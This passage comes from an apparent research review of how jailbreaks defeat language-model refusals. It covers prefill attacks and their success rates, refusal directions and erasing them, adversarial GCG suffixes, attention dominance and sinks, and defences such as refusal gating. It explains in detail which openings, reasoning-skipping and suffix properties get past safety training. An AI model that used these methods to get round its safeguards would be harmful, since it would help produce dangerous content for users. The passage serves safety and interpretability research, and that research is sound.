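The finding is a little narrower than the count of 50 models suggests. The models include base versions of Llama 3, which had no trained refusals to overcome. The largest base model, with 405 billion parameters, complied with 95.0% of requests without a prefill. When asked each request 115 times without a prefill, the eight Llama 3 chat models gave at least one harmful answer to between 67% and 93% of the requests. Prefills raised these already high rates to about 97% or 98%.

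Larger models were no safer in general. Within most families, the success rate with every kind of prefill allowed was about the same at every size. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family it rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest this may be because the larger two use only part of the network for each token. But the Instruct models of the same three sizes had rates of 85.5%, 96.6% and 96.6%, so any effect of this design must be smaller than the effect of training.

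Rates this close to 100% can also hide differences between models. Two models from the same DeepSeek-R1 update, with 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, scored 95.0% and 99.4% when success with any prefill counted. When only the most effective kind of prefill for each model counted, they scored 53.1% and 96.1%. The larger model was much more susceptible to a single kind of prefill, though the models differ in more than size.

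### It matters what the first words are

Struppek and colleagues found that some kinds of opening work much better than others, whereas in the simplest version of shallow alignment, any opening that isn't a refusal should be enough. Averaged over the six large models, a generic statement of agreement worked on only 19.6% of requests, one that also named the request worked on 47.1%, and the best kind of opening overall worked on 73.7%. Openings that broke up or scrambled the text generally did badly, although they replaced the refusal just as completely.

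This fits better with the idea that a model continues the text in front of it. A generic agreement can lead into almost anything, including a safe alternative or a later refusal. An opening that names the subject has fewer natural continuations, most of which are answers. Scrambled text gives the model little to continue.

The same idea may explain why the older experiments found such a large effect from so few tokens. Qi and colleagues used the beginnings of real harmful answers, which are usually about the subject from the start, and didn't test whether a generic opening of the same length would work as well. Struppek and colleagues didn't isolate the cause either, because naming the request also makes the opening longer. They list length and structure among the factors that still need systematic study.

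Kwon's small models, however, refused less often when their answers began with short, generic agreement. Six such prefills cut his main model's refusals from 100% to between 0% and 37%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Struppek and colleagues, because Kwon checked whether refusal phrases were missing, while they required a detailed harmful answer. The results still suggest that the simple account describes the small models of 2024 better than the large ones of early 2026.

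### Prefills in models that reason first

For GPT-OSS 120B, success depended most on whether the prefill was placed in the reasoning or in the final answer. With all 23 kinds of prefill allowed, those placed in the reasoning succeeded on 25.1% of requests, while those placed in the final answer, with the reasoning skipped, succeeded on 100%. Results for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B were almost the same, at 25.7% and 99.4%.

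Struppek and colleagues read the answers and found that a prefill in the reasoning stage usually failed because the model went on to explain briefly why it couldn't allow the request, then refused. But a prefill made specifically for GPT-OSS 120B succeeded on 92.2% of requests, so the 25.1% figure applies to general-purpose prefills and is not an upper limit.

Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS 120B easier to attack even when nobody supplied the first words of the answer. Over 115 tries without a prefill, the attack success rate was 0.6% with reasoning and 29.6% without it. Much of the model's refusing evidently happens during its reasoning.

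DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Without a prefill, attacks succeeded 83.2% of the time with reasoning and 14.0% when the reasoning was skipped. Harmful material anywhere in the output counted as a success, so these figures can't show that reasoning made the final answers six times as likely to be harmful. In DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, successful attacks on the reasoning stage typically produced the harmful content in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal.

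Those late refusals are hard to explain if depth is measured in tokens. A model may write a lot of harmful reasoning and still refuse as soon as it reaches its final answer. Like ordinary refusals, these come at the start of the answer, wherever that falls in the sequence.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they inserted the template's marker for the start of an assistant turn into the middle of a harmful answer. Many models then refused, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time even after a 500-token prefill. Refusing seems to be tied at least partly to the start of a reply, which would explain why a prefill at the start of GPT-OSS's final answer was so effective.

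### How much the figures depend on the counting

Counting harmful reasoning as a success makes sense for an open-weight model, because the person running it can read the reasoning, so a refusal at the end doesn't keep the harmful content from them. Struppek and colleagues report that this content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code. If a service hides the reasoning from its users, the same output could be a successful refusal, so these rates shouldn't be applied to such services.

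Allowing 115 tries also has a large effect. On DeepSeek-R1, prefills raised the success rate by only 16 points when both conditions had 115 tries, because the unmodified requests often succeeded eventually. With five tries, the success rate was 53.6% for the best group of unmodified requests and 96.1% for the best kind of prefill, a gap of 42.5 points. The five-try comparison is more useful for judging the effect of the prefill itself, while the 115-try comparison shows whether a patient person could get a harmful answer at all.

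The results also depend on the choice of requests. On StrongREJECT, a second set of 313 requests covering a wider range of harms, DeepSeek-R1's rate without a prefill was 21.7%, compared with 83.2% on the main set. Prefills raised it to 90.1%, so the effect of prefilling looks much larger on the second set. The 83.2% is therefore not a general measure of how often repetition gets that model to comply.

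The judges are the weakest part of the measurement. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, one judge alone put the success rate at 95.5% and the other at 100%, but the rate fell to 75.4% when both had to flag the same answer as harmful. Each judge flagged at least one of the 115 answers to almost every request, but they often disagreed about which one.

Judge errors matter much more with repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 115 harmless answers about 69% of the time. If two judges err independently of each other, the chance that they both wrongly flag the same answer at least once is about 1%. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the protection is smaller than that, but requiring the judges to agree was still the right choice.

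It also affects the conclusion about GPT-OSS 120B. With prefills in the reasoning stage, the two judges separately gave 40.2% and 84.4%, far above the joint figure of 25.1%. The judge that gave the higher figure also flagged something on 46.9% of requests with no prefill, compared with 7.8% for the other judge, so it seems too quick to call this model's answers harmful. The contrast with final-answer prefills still holds, because both judges gave 100% there, but how strongly the model resists prefills in its reasoning stage is uncertain.

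### What skipping the reasoning costs

A judge can call an answer harmful and detailed without knowing whether it is correct. Struppek and colleagues didn't have experts check the harmful answers, but they measured how prefills affect a model's abilities on harmless questions.

GPT-OSS 120B normally solved 96.2% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When a prefill in the final answer made it skip its reasoning, almost every kind of prefill lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on MATH-500 with most kinds of prefill, and a few kinds even raised their scores slightly.

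All of those prefills skipped the reasoning stage, but the drops ranged from 10 to 54 points, so losing that stage isn't the only cause. Some openings must be worse places to start a solution than others. A run that skipped the reasoning without a prefill would show how much of the drop comes from each. The prefill made specifically for GPT-OSS 120B did not skip the reasoning, and it lowered the score by only 4.8 points on the same problems.

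Because of this loss, the near-perfect success rates don't show that the model can still help with difficult requests. Most of the 179 harmful requests are for general information and need little reasoning, so a model that can no longer work through a hard problem may still answer them fluently. Struppek and colleagues didn't test requests that need specialised technical work. On those, both judges could count an answer from GPT-OSS without its reasoning as a success even if it was wrong.

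## What added text does to the model's internal refusal signal

Researchers can read the vectors an open-weight model computes while answering and look for a pattern that correlates with refusal. They can also edit those vectors without changing the prompt and check whether the model still refuses.

### Finding a refusal direction and testing it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did both with 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. They read these at the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. For every layer and every such token, they subtracted one average from the other:

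r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

This gave many candidate vectors per model. The researchers tested them on a separate set of requests and picked the one that best removed refusals when erased and best caused them when added, while changing little else. The direction of that vector is the model's refusal direction.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (6, 3) and (8, 1), with a mean of (7, 2), and two harmless requests give (5, −3) and (3, −1), with a mean of (4, −2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by 5 gives the direction as a unit vector, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The refusal signal in an activation x is the dot product x · r̂. For the harmful request at (6, 3) it is 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0, and for the harmless one at (5, −3) it is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6.

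Erasing the direction subtracts exactly that component:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Removing the component along r̂ turns (6, 3) into (2.4, −1.8), which has a refusal signal of zero, and leaves the component at right angles to r̂ unchanged. Adding r to the harmless prompt's vector, (5, −3), gives (8, 1) and raises its refusal signal from 0.6 to 5.6.

The averages alone show only a correlation. Harmful and harmless requests may also differ in length, topic or phrasing, and r will reflect those differences too. But editing r changed whether the models refused, so it doesn't reflect only those differences. When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added r at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't provide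 them because yoga might be dangerous.

The direction therefore causally influences refusal, but these tests don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent refusal, harm or danger, or may have no simple interpretation.

### How much of refusal one direction explains

Even with the direction removed, text placed before the request could still prevent many harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from Llama 2 7B and tested it on 159 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them with no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B, whose default system prompt is minimal, gave harmful answers to 74.8% without that prompt and 79.2% with it. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain this difference between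 the models. Still, a system prompt can apparently reduce Llama 2's harmful answers through a mechanism that doesn't need this direction.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (*The Geometry of Refusal*, 2025) later identified several more directions that barely affect one another and still weaken refusal when erased. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that in the newer Qwen3 family, erasing one direction suppresses refusal in the small models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Size can't be the whole reason, because erasing one direction did suppress refusal in the older Qwen 72B. Developers can also train a model to spread refusal across several directions. In one such model, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that GCG suffixes weakened each of five directions by only 10% to 15%.

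Adding the refusal signal also isn't simply the reverse of erasing it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, gave models questions with two possible answers, along with an instruction either to answer or to withhold the answer. They then copied activations from one run into the other. In Qwen2.5 7B, copying the last token's activation from the answering run was enough to make the model give the answer it had been told to withhold. Copying that token's activation in the other direction produced no refusals, but copying the activations of the last three tokens produced them 84% of the time. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, adding or erasing the average difference between the runs did almost nothing, although most of the difference still lay along one direction. A direction can evidently distinguish refusing from answering even when changing it has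 little effect on which one the model does. Most of this evidence comes from refusals requested in the prompt, which may work differently from trained ones.

### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues also measured how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal signal. They found one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and chose 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request three times: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. For comparison, they ran 128 harmless requests.

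At each layer, they took the activation of the last token before the answer and computed its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. This similarity is the refusal signal divided by the length of the activation, so it can't exceed 1. In the two-number example, the similarity is 0.89 for the harmful (6, 3) and 0.10 for the harmless (5, −3).

The similarity was high for the unchanged harmful requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests. The random suffixes are an important control, because they rule out the possibility that any string of that length would have hidden the request from the model. (Arditi and colleagues traced the fall to attention heads that normally read the request.)

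This result comes from one suffix on one very small model, as they point out. Testing more suffixes wouldn't show that the fall in the signal caused the model to comply. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last token's activation, so that activation has to differ between an answer that starts with a refusal and one that doesn't. Some fall in the signal is therefore almost guaranteed for any suffix that works. To show that the fall caused the compliance, an experimenter would have to leave the suffix in place, restore the signal, and see whether the model refuses again.

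### Forty thousand suffixes

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, for each of four models. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

They split the effect of each suffix into two parts. The push is the fall in the refusal signal, and the sideways shift is the size of the change at right angles to the refusal direction. If a suffix moves the activation in the example from (6, 3) to (4, −2), the signal falls from 6.0 to 0.8, a push of 5.2. The activation moves a total distance of √29, or about 5.4, so by the Pythagorean theorem the sideways shift is √(29 − 5.2²) = 1.4.

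A statistical model then estimated how each part affects the odds of a harmful answer with the other measured factors at their averages. The table converts the coefficients into multipliers on those odds for a one-standard-deviation increase in each part.

| Model | Larger push | Larger sideways shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | odds × 21 | odds × 1.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | odds × 32 | odds × 0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | odds × 37 | odds × 0.8 |
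| Llama 3.2 1B | odds × 2.9 | odds × 1.7 |

The push was a better predictor than the sideways shift on every model, though only modestly better on Llama 3.2. When analyzed alone, the sideways shift seemed to multiply the odds on Llama 2 by about 13. This effect disappeared once the analysis included the push, presumably because suffixes that move the activation a lot tend to both push it and shift it sideways.

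Compared with a result from a single suffix, this is much stronger evidence that successful suffixes usually lower the refusal signal. It is still a correlation, so the drop could be a cause of compliance or an early sign of it.

### Searching for suffixes that lower the signal

If a lower signal causes compliance, a search that aims only to lower it should find suffixes that stop the model refusing. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. They kept GCG's method of swapping tokens but changed its goal from making an agreeable opening likely to lowering the refusal signal. They tried five versions of the new goal, which differed mainly in the layers and tokens they covered. The table compares the resulting suffixes with no suffix, ordinary GCG and erasing the refusal direction.

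| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful, LlamaGuard | Harmful, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary GCG | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low signal at one token, all layers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low signal at one layer, all tokens | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Negative signal at one layer and token | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Low signal at one layer and token | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
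| Low signal at all layers and tokens | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Direction erased, no suffix | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Cakar and colleagues take the success of the widest goal as a sign that refusal is spread across the network rather than located at one layer and token. They concede that a wider goal may simply give the search more information.

The table gives little support to the first reading, that covering more of the network is what matters. The goal covering a whole layer and the goal covering all layers at one token both did slightly worse than the goal covering a single place. "All tokens" covers less than it seems to, because a suffix can't change the activations of a request that comes before it. Each result rests on one suffix, so the order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance.

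The two right-hand columns are more informative. The suffixes removed refusal phrases from most answers, but the two harm classifiers judged at most 9% of those answers harmful. When the direction was erased instead, the figures were 54% and 62%. One likely reason is that erasing continues while the model writes, whereas the search lowered the signal only in the prompt, and the signal may recover during the answer. The suffixes may also have confused the model, so that its answers contained neither refusal phrases nor anything useful. Even with no suffix, 39% of the answers contained none of the listed phrases, though neither classifier judged any of them harmful. The experiment is decent evidence that a suffix aimed at the signal can change how an answer is worded, but it does little to show that lowering the signal in the prompt is enough to make the model comply.

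### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A low refusal signal could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but answers anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by reading activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the template before the answer.

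The analysis looked mainly at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the message, the model's internal representations of the accepted harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests, and its representations of the refused harmless requests resembled those of other harmless requests. At the end of the template, both groups instead resembled requests that had received the same treatment. Removing the template tokens after the message also lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

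Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second, again by subtracting averages. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test where the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they inserted a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

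This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, at least in models of this size. It also suggests that in the yoga example, the model may have refused first and then produced a reason to match, without having judged yoga to be harmful.

GCG suffixes seem to mostly change the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place. When a suffix got requests past the model, a detector based on the harmfulness signal still flagged 100% of them as harmful on Llama 2, 91% on Llama 3 and 100% on Qwen2. It flagged only 42%, 65% and 75% of requests reworded to sound persuasive, so rewording more often changes whether the model classifies a request as harmful. Yang and colleagues found a similar split with prefills.

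The detector measures the signal at the end of the suffix. A suffix could not change the signal at the end of the original request, which comes before it. The result would be more convincing if the same suffixes were also tested on harmless requests, to check that the detector isn't simply reacting to gibberish.

Added text can also make the harm signal clearer. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) computed a direction separating malicious from benign inputs and tested it on attacks from a source not used to compute it. In Gemma, the direction ranked a malicious input above a benign one 74% of the time with no suffix and about 93% of the time with any of the suffixes tested. Suffixes that asked the model to classify the input also made the directions for different kinds of attack much more similar, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.18 to 0.90. Llama and Qwen already reached 93%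 and 96% without a suffix, so there was little room for improvement.

### Suffixes as features

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a rival account in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They suggest that a suffix which looks like nonsense may carry a meaningful feature, such as "answer in numbered points", and that a strong enough feature overrides everything else in the prompt, including the reasons to refuse.

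To test this, they had a model rewrite the answers to 1,000 harmless requests as poems or as structured points. They then searched for two suffixes, one to produce each style. On Llama 2 7B, the poem suffix produced verse in 87.2% of answers to new harmless requests, and the structure suffix produced structured points in 86.8%. On 520 harmful requests, the structure suffix got harmful answers 67.8% of the time and the poem suffix never did. On Mistral 7B, which refuses less reliably, both suffixes got harmful answers to most of the harmful requests.

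A search that used only harmless examples found a suffix that also weakened refusal, which is hard to explain if such suffixes work only through meaningless quirks of the network. But the poem suffix imposed its style just as reliably on Llama 2 without weakening refusal, so carrying a feature isn't enough on its own to have that effect.

Zhao, Li and colleagues explain the difference by the strength of the feature, which they measure with a correlation. They take the model's final activation for the request alone (Hₚ), for the suffix alone (Hₛ), and for the two together (Hₚ₊ₛ). They then compare two Pearson correlations:

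corr(Hₚ, Hₚ₊ₛ) and corr(Hₛ, Hₚ₊ₛ)

A Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two vectors after subtracting each vector's average. The request dominates if the full prompt's vector correlates more with the request's than with the suffix's, and otherwise the suffix dominates. Twenty exclamation marks had almost no influence by this measure. When the suffixes were made of trained vectors instead of words, the request dominated with the poem suffix, at 0.95, but the suffix dominated with the structure one, at 0.78. Some suffixes found from harmful examples scored above 0.8 while the request scored below 0.3, and they made even harmless answers repetitive or turned them into simple programs. Zhao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that others had no visible style.

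The measure can't distinguish this account from suppression of refusal, because it weighs every part of the activation equally. Suppose an activation has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the refusal direction. Erasing that component leaves a vector whose similarity to the original is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. The request would still seem to dominate, even though the refusal signal was gone. A high correlation with the suffix can't distinguish the two explanations either, since it doesn't show which part of the change affected the refusal.

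The two accounts predict different results when an experimenter edits the activations. If a suffix works by suppressing refusal, restoring the refusal signal should bring refusals back even with the suffix in place. If the suffix's feature outweighs refusal instead, the signal should stay high when the suffix succeeds, and restoring it should change little. The low signals that Arditi, Ball and their colleagues measured are evidence that the feature doesn't only outweigh refusal. They don't rule out a combination of the two accounts, in which the feature lowers the signal.

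An ordinary formatting instruction provides some evidence for that combination. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused when asked to answer with a letter, even on questions that it usually refused when it had to answer in its own words. On those questions, the letter format lowered the cosine similarity with the refusal direction from about 0.115 to 0.036, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. The instruction to reply with a letter had the largest effect, and placing it in the system prompt or the user's message made little difference.

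They then switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. So the heads that help choose the letter were also partly suppressing refusal, as one would expect if a feature of the answer suppresses the refusal signal. But most of the suppression remained after they were switched off, and the effects were much weaker in Qwen3 8B.

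## How added text takes over the model's attention

Researchers usually measure the refusal signal at the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so they enter the network with no information about the request or any suffix. They can get that information only through attention, so a suffix that lowers the refusal signal there must act through attention, directly or through other tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of what reaches the template tokens comes from the suffix, and tested the effect of blocking that contribution.

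### Dividing attention's output into shares

A layer has many attention heads and adds up their outputs, each of which is an average of value vectors with weights Aᵢⱼ. The total at position i is therefore a sum with one vector for each token up to that position:

tᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ = Σₕ A⁽ʰ⁾ᵢⱼ v⁽ʰ⁾ⱼ

Here h runs over the heads, and cᵢⱼ is the contribution of token j. The suffix's contribution, c_S, is the sum of its tokens' contributions. The contributions of the suffix, the request and the template add up to t.

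The dominance score turns each contribution into a share of the total. It measures how far the contribution extends in the direction of t, as a fraction of t's length:

D(S) = (c_S · t) / (t · t)

The shares sum to 1 because the contributions sum to t, and t · t divided by itself is 1. The table gives a made-up example for the last template token, with one head and vectors of two numbers.

| Part of the prompt | Attention weight | Contribution | Dominance score |
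|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.2 | (1, 3) | 0.26 |
| Suffix | 0.3 | (6, 2) | 0.60 |
| Template | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.0 | (8, 6) | 1.00 |

The suffix's dot product with the total is 6 × 8 + 2 × 6 = 60, and the total's dot product with itself is 100. The suffix therefore supplies 60% of the output with 30% of the attention. The template receives half the attention but supplies only 14% of the output because its value vectors are short, so attention weights alone can be a poor guide to which tokens matter.

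A share can also be negative, when a contribution points against the total, and then the other shares sum to more than 1.

The score measures how much the suffix contributes, but not what it contributes. The suffix "Reply in French" could have a high dominance score without affecting refusal. To connect dominance with refusal, an experimenter has to interfere with the flow and see what the model does.

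### Cutting the flow and copying it

Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the flow of information from the suffix to the last template tokens in attacks that had succeeded. Nearly all of the attacks then failed.

The usual way to make such a cut is to set the attention scores for those pairs of tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. In the example, the request's weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.29 and the template's from 0.5 to 0.71. The cut therefore removes what the suffix was adding and also gives the request a larger share, and the result alone can't show which of these effects stopped the attacks.

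Cutting the suffix off from a few template tokens narrows down where it acts. The suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes its answer, so it could in principle influence each word directly. If that were its main route, the cut would have little effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow because it depends on the few tokens just before the answer.

This first result might have a mundane explanation, however. Cutting the suffix off from the last template token might just remove the agreeable opening that GCG optimized the suffix to produce, so the model refuses as usual.

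The next test dealt with this by supplying the agreeable opening as a prefill and making the same cut. Most of the attacks still failed. If the suffix worked only by forcing an agreeable opening, the cut would have made little difference, because the prefill already provided that opening. So the suffix must also change something at the template tokens that affects how the answer continues after its opening.

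This fits Struppek and colleagues' results on larger models better than it fits Kwon's results on a small one. In the larger models, a general statement of agreement was often not enough.

In the last of the three tests, Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the activations involved in this flow from successful attacks into failed ones, most of which then succeeded. The flow is therefore often enough to turn a failed attack into a successful one, and the cuts show that it is also needed.

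Copying the activations gives somewhat weaker evidence than the cuts. The model determines how to begin its response at the template tokens, so activations from a successful run may contain the decision to comply as well as whatever led to it. Copying that decision would produce compliance regardless of how the suffix had caused it. The cut with a prefill avoids this problem and is the most informative of the three experiments.

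### Why a dominant suffix works on many requests

GCG suffixes were unusually dominant, with scores more than 1.5 times those of the other suffix types compared. All the suffixes were in the same position, so a general tendency to attend to recent tokens can't explain the difference.

High dominance should also make a suffix more universal, meaning that it works on a larger share of requests. If a suffix takes 20% of a head's attention, the head's output still depends mainly on the request, but at 90% the output is nearly the same for every request. A suffix that stops one refusal in the second case will therefore probably stop others. The model's answer can still be about the right subject, presumably because the answer's tokens draw on the request directly.

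Ben-Tov and colleagues found this relationship in their collection of GCG suffixes, where dominance and universality had a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. That is too large to plausibly be due to chance, since even an effective sample of 300, one for each search, would give a standard error of about 0.04.

A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance in layer 20 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55 squared is about 0.30). The rest must depend on other things, such as what the suffix contributes and what happens in other layers. The 0.55 is also somewhat inflated if layer 20 was singled out because the correlation was highest there.

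Deliberately changing the mechanism gives better evidence than the correlation does. Ben-Tov and colleagues used their findings to make GCG suffixes up to five times more universal in some cases. When they instead weakened the suffix's influence on the template tokens while the model was running, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on three models. Scores on tests of general ability fell by about two points or less.

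Cutting connections inside a network can damage it, so the models in the earlier tests might have failed to give harmful answers only because they could no longer give coherent ones. The suppression test makes that a poor explanation, since the models could still do nearly everything else.

The starting success rate of 60% reflects the mix of test prompts that Ben-Tov and colleagues put together, not GCG in general. A mix with weaker suffixes would have started lower. The relative falls are more useful. Between 15% and 40% of the original successes remained, depending on the model, so either the suppression was incomplete or some suffixes also work in another way. The falls might also differ with another mix, because suppression reduces the effect of the most dominant suffixes the most.

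### Attention sinks

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that language models of all sizes, given all kinds of input, put a significant share of their attention on the first token, even when it is unimportant. Researchers call a token an attention sink when it receives disproportionate attention from later tokens. Attention sinks appear while a model is learning to predict text, so safety training doesn't create them.

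A common explanation is that attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when nothing in the current text is useful. Putting that weight on a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the output. The template in the invented example behaves much like such a token, receiving half the attention but contributing 14% of the output.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes these sinks as crucial for fluent text, so a developer can't simply remove them. The paper also links them to a failure in which a model told to repeat a single word drifts into unrelated text. Plain repetition can therefore disturb a model's behaviour without any search for disruptive text.

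Besides the start-of-text marker, punctuation marks and template tokens often act as sinks. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Weakening their influence cut attack success by up to 84%, while strengthening it raised success by up to 276%.

Both figures are relative changes. A cut of 84% would take a success rate of 50% down to 8%, and a rise of 276% would take 20% up to about 75%. These are the largest changes observed, so a typical change may be much smaller. Still, attack success rose and fell with the influence across several models and several methods of finding suffixes. The largest cut is close to the largest fall in Ben-Tov and colleagues' suppression test, 85%, although the two experiments changed different things.

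The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sinks change the activation along that direction at each layer, and these changes add up to a lower refusal signal. For example, if the signal would normally be 6.0 and the sinks subtract 0.2 at each of 26 layers, it ends at 0.8.

This gradual build-up could help explain why a suffix gains anything by becoming a sink, when an ordinary sink adds almost nothing to the output. A contribution too small to matter in one layer could still matter after 26 layers if it always has the same sign. The sinks in a suffix may also have longer value vectors than ordinary sinks, in which case they resemble the first token only in the high attention they receive.

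### Crowding out the request, or pushing against refusal

A suffix could lower the refusal signal by taking attention away from the request or by adding a negative refusal signal of its own. Suppose an attention head's output has a refusal signal of 6 without a suffix. If a suffix takes half of the attention and adds nothing along the refusal direction, the signal falls to 3. If the suffix takes the same share but its own vector has a signal of −4, the result is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1. In that case, the reduced attention to the request accounts for three points of the fall, and the suffix's negative signal accounts for the other two.

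*Attention Slipping* (2025) emphasises dilution, reporting that models attend less and less to the unsafe request as a jailbreak takes hold. It tests this across different types of jailbreak, including role play and adversarial suffixes. The paper treats any jailbreak as context built before and after the request, so its account is meant to cover prefixes too. It also finds that the effectiveness of two existing defences depended on how much attention to the request they restored.

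The proposed remedy is to sharpen attention by dividing the attention scores for the user's prompt by a temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two weights. If a request token has a weight of 0.3 and a suffix token 0.2, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.25. If the weights are reversed, sharpening favours the suffix token by the same amount. The remedy should therefore work only where individual request tokens still outscore the suffix's tokens. That can happen even when the suffix gets more attention in total, because 20 tokens with small weights may together outweigh one token with a large weight.

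Two results give the push some support. The sink experiments showed changes specifically along the refusal direction, and Ball and colleagues found that the fall in the refusal signal predicted a suffix's success better than any other feature of the suffix they measured. Neither result rules out dilution, since taking attention away from a harmful request would also lower the signal.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a gate that restores the refusal signal while leaving the suffix in the prompt. When a detector flags the prompt, the gate adds the refusal direction to the model's activations at the attention step. The test used Mistral 7B, an older open-weight model, with a separate GCG suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. Attack success fell from 41% (95% confidence interval 32% to 51%) to 18% (12% to 27%). Responses to the attacks were real refusals, and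 the share of harmless requests that the model refused stayed at 11%.

This is decent evidence that a stronger refusal signal can overcome a suffix. It is weaker evidence that the suffix worked by lowering the signal, because adding the refusal direction can also make a model refuse a harmless question with no suffix. A more exact test would restore the signal only to its level without the suffix. If the model then refused again, the loss of signal would have been the cause.

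The detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, so the suffixes hadn't hidden whatever it responds to. Zhao, Huang and colleagues likewise found that GCG suffixes mostly leave a model's harmfulness signal in place. The gate result covers only one model because, with the same number of search steps, attack success was only 0% on Llama 3.1 8B and 6.7% on Qwen2.5 7B, the other two transformers.

### Prefixes that succeed with little attention

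An adversarial prefix can succeed without dominating the model's attention. Eddoubi and colleagues took the successful attacks from their comparison of prefixes and suffixes and measured how much the answer's tokens attended to the adversarial text and to the request. When the text was a suffix, the later layers attended to it more than to the request, as in earlier studies. When it was a prefix, most layers attended more to the request, and only the earlier layers attended more to the prefix.

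Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that the reported link between attention and attack success is incomplete when researchers look only at the middle and later layers, and that explanations based on attention depend on where the added text appears. They suggest combining attention with other internal measures, such as the refusal direction.

Their measure is quite different from the dominance score, though. They average the attention weights over the tokens in each part:

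s = (1 / (number of tokens in the part × number of answer tokens)) × Σ (attention weights)

Averaging attention over tokens doesn't account for a text's length. Suppose a request has 12 tokens with an average weight of 0.020, and a prefix has 20 tokens with an average weight of 0.015. The request has the higher score, but the prefix receives more total attention (0.30 against 0.24). The measure also leaves out the value vectors, so it can't show which part contributes more to the output. It covers attention from the answer's tokens, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests concern the template tokens just before the answer. A prefix could in principle dominate the template tokens but receive little attention from the answer.

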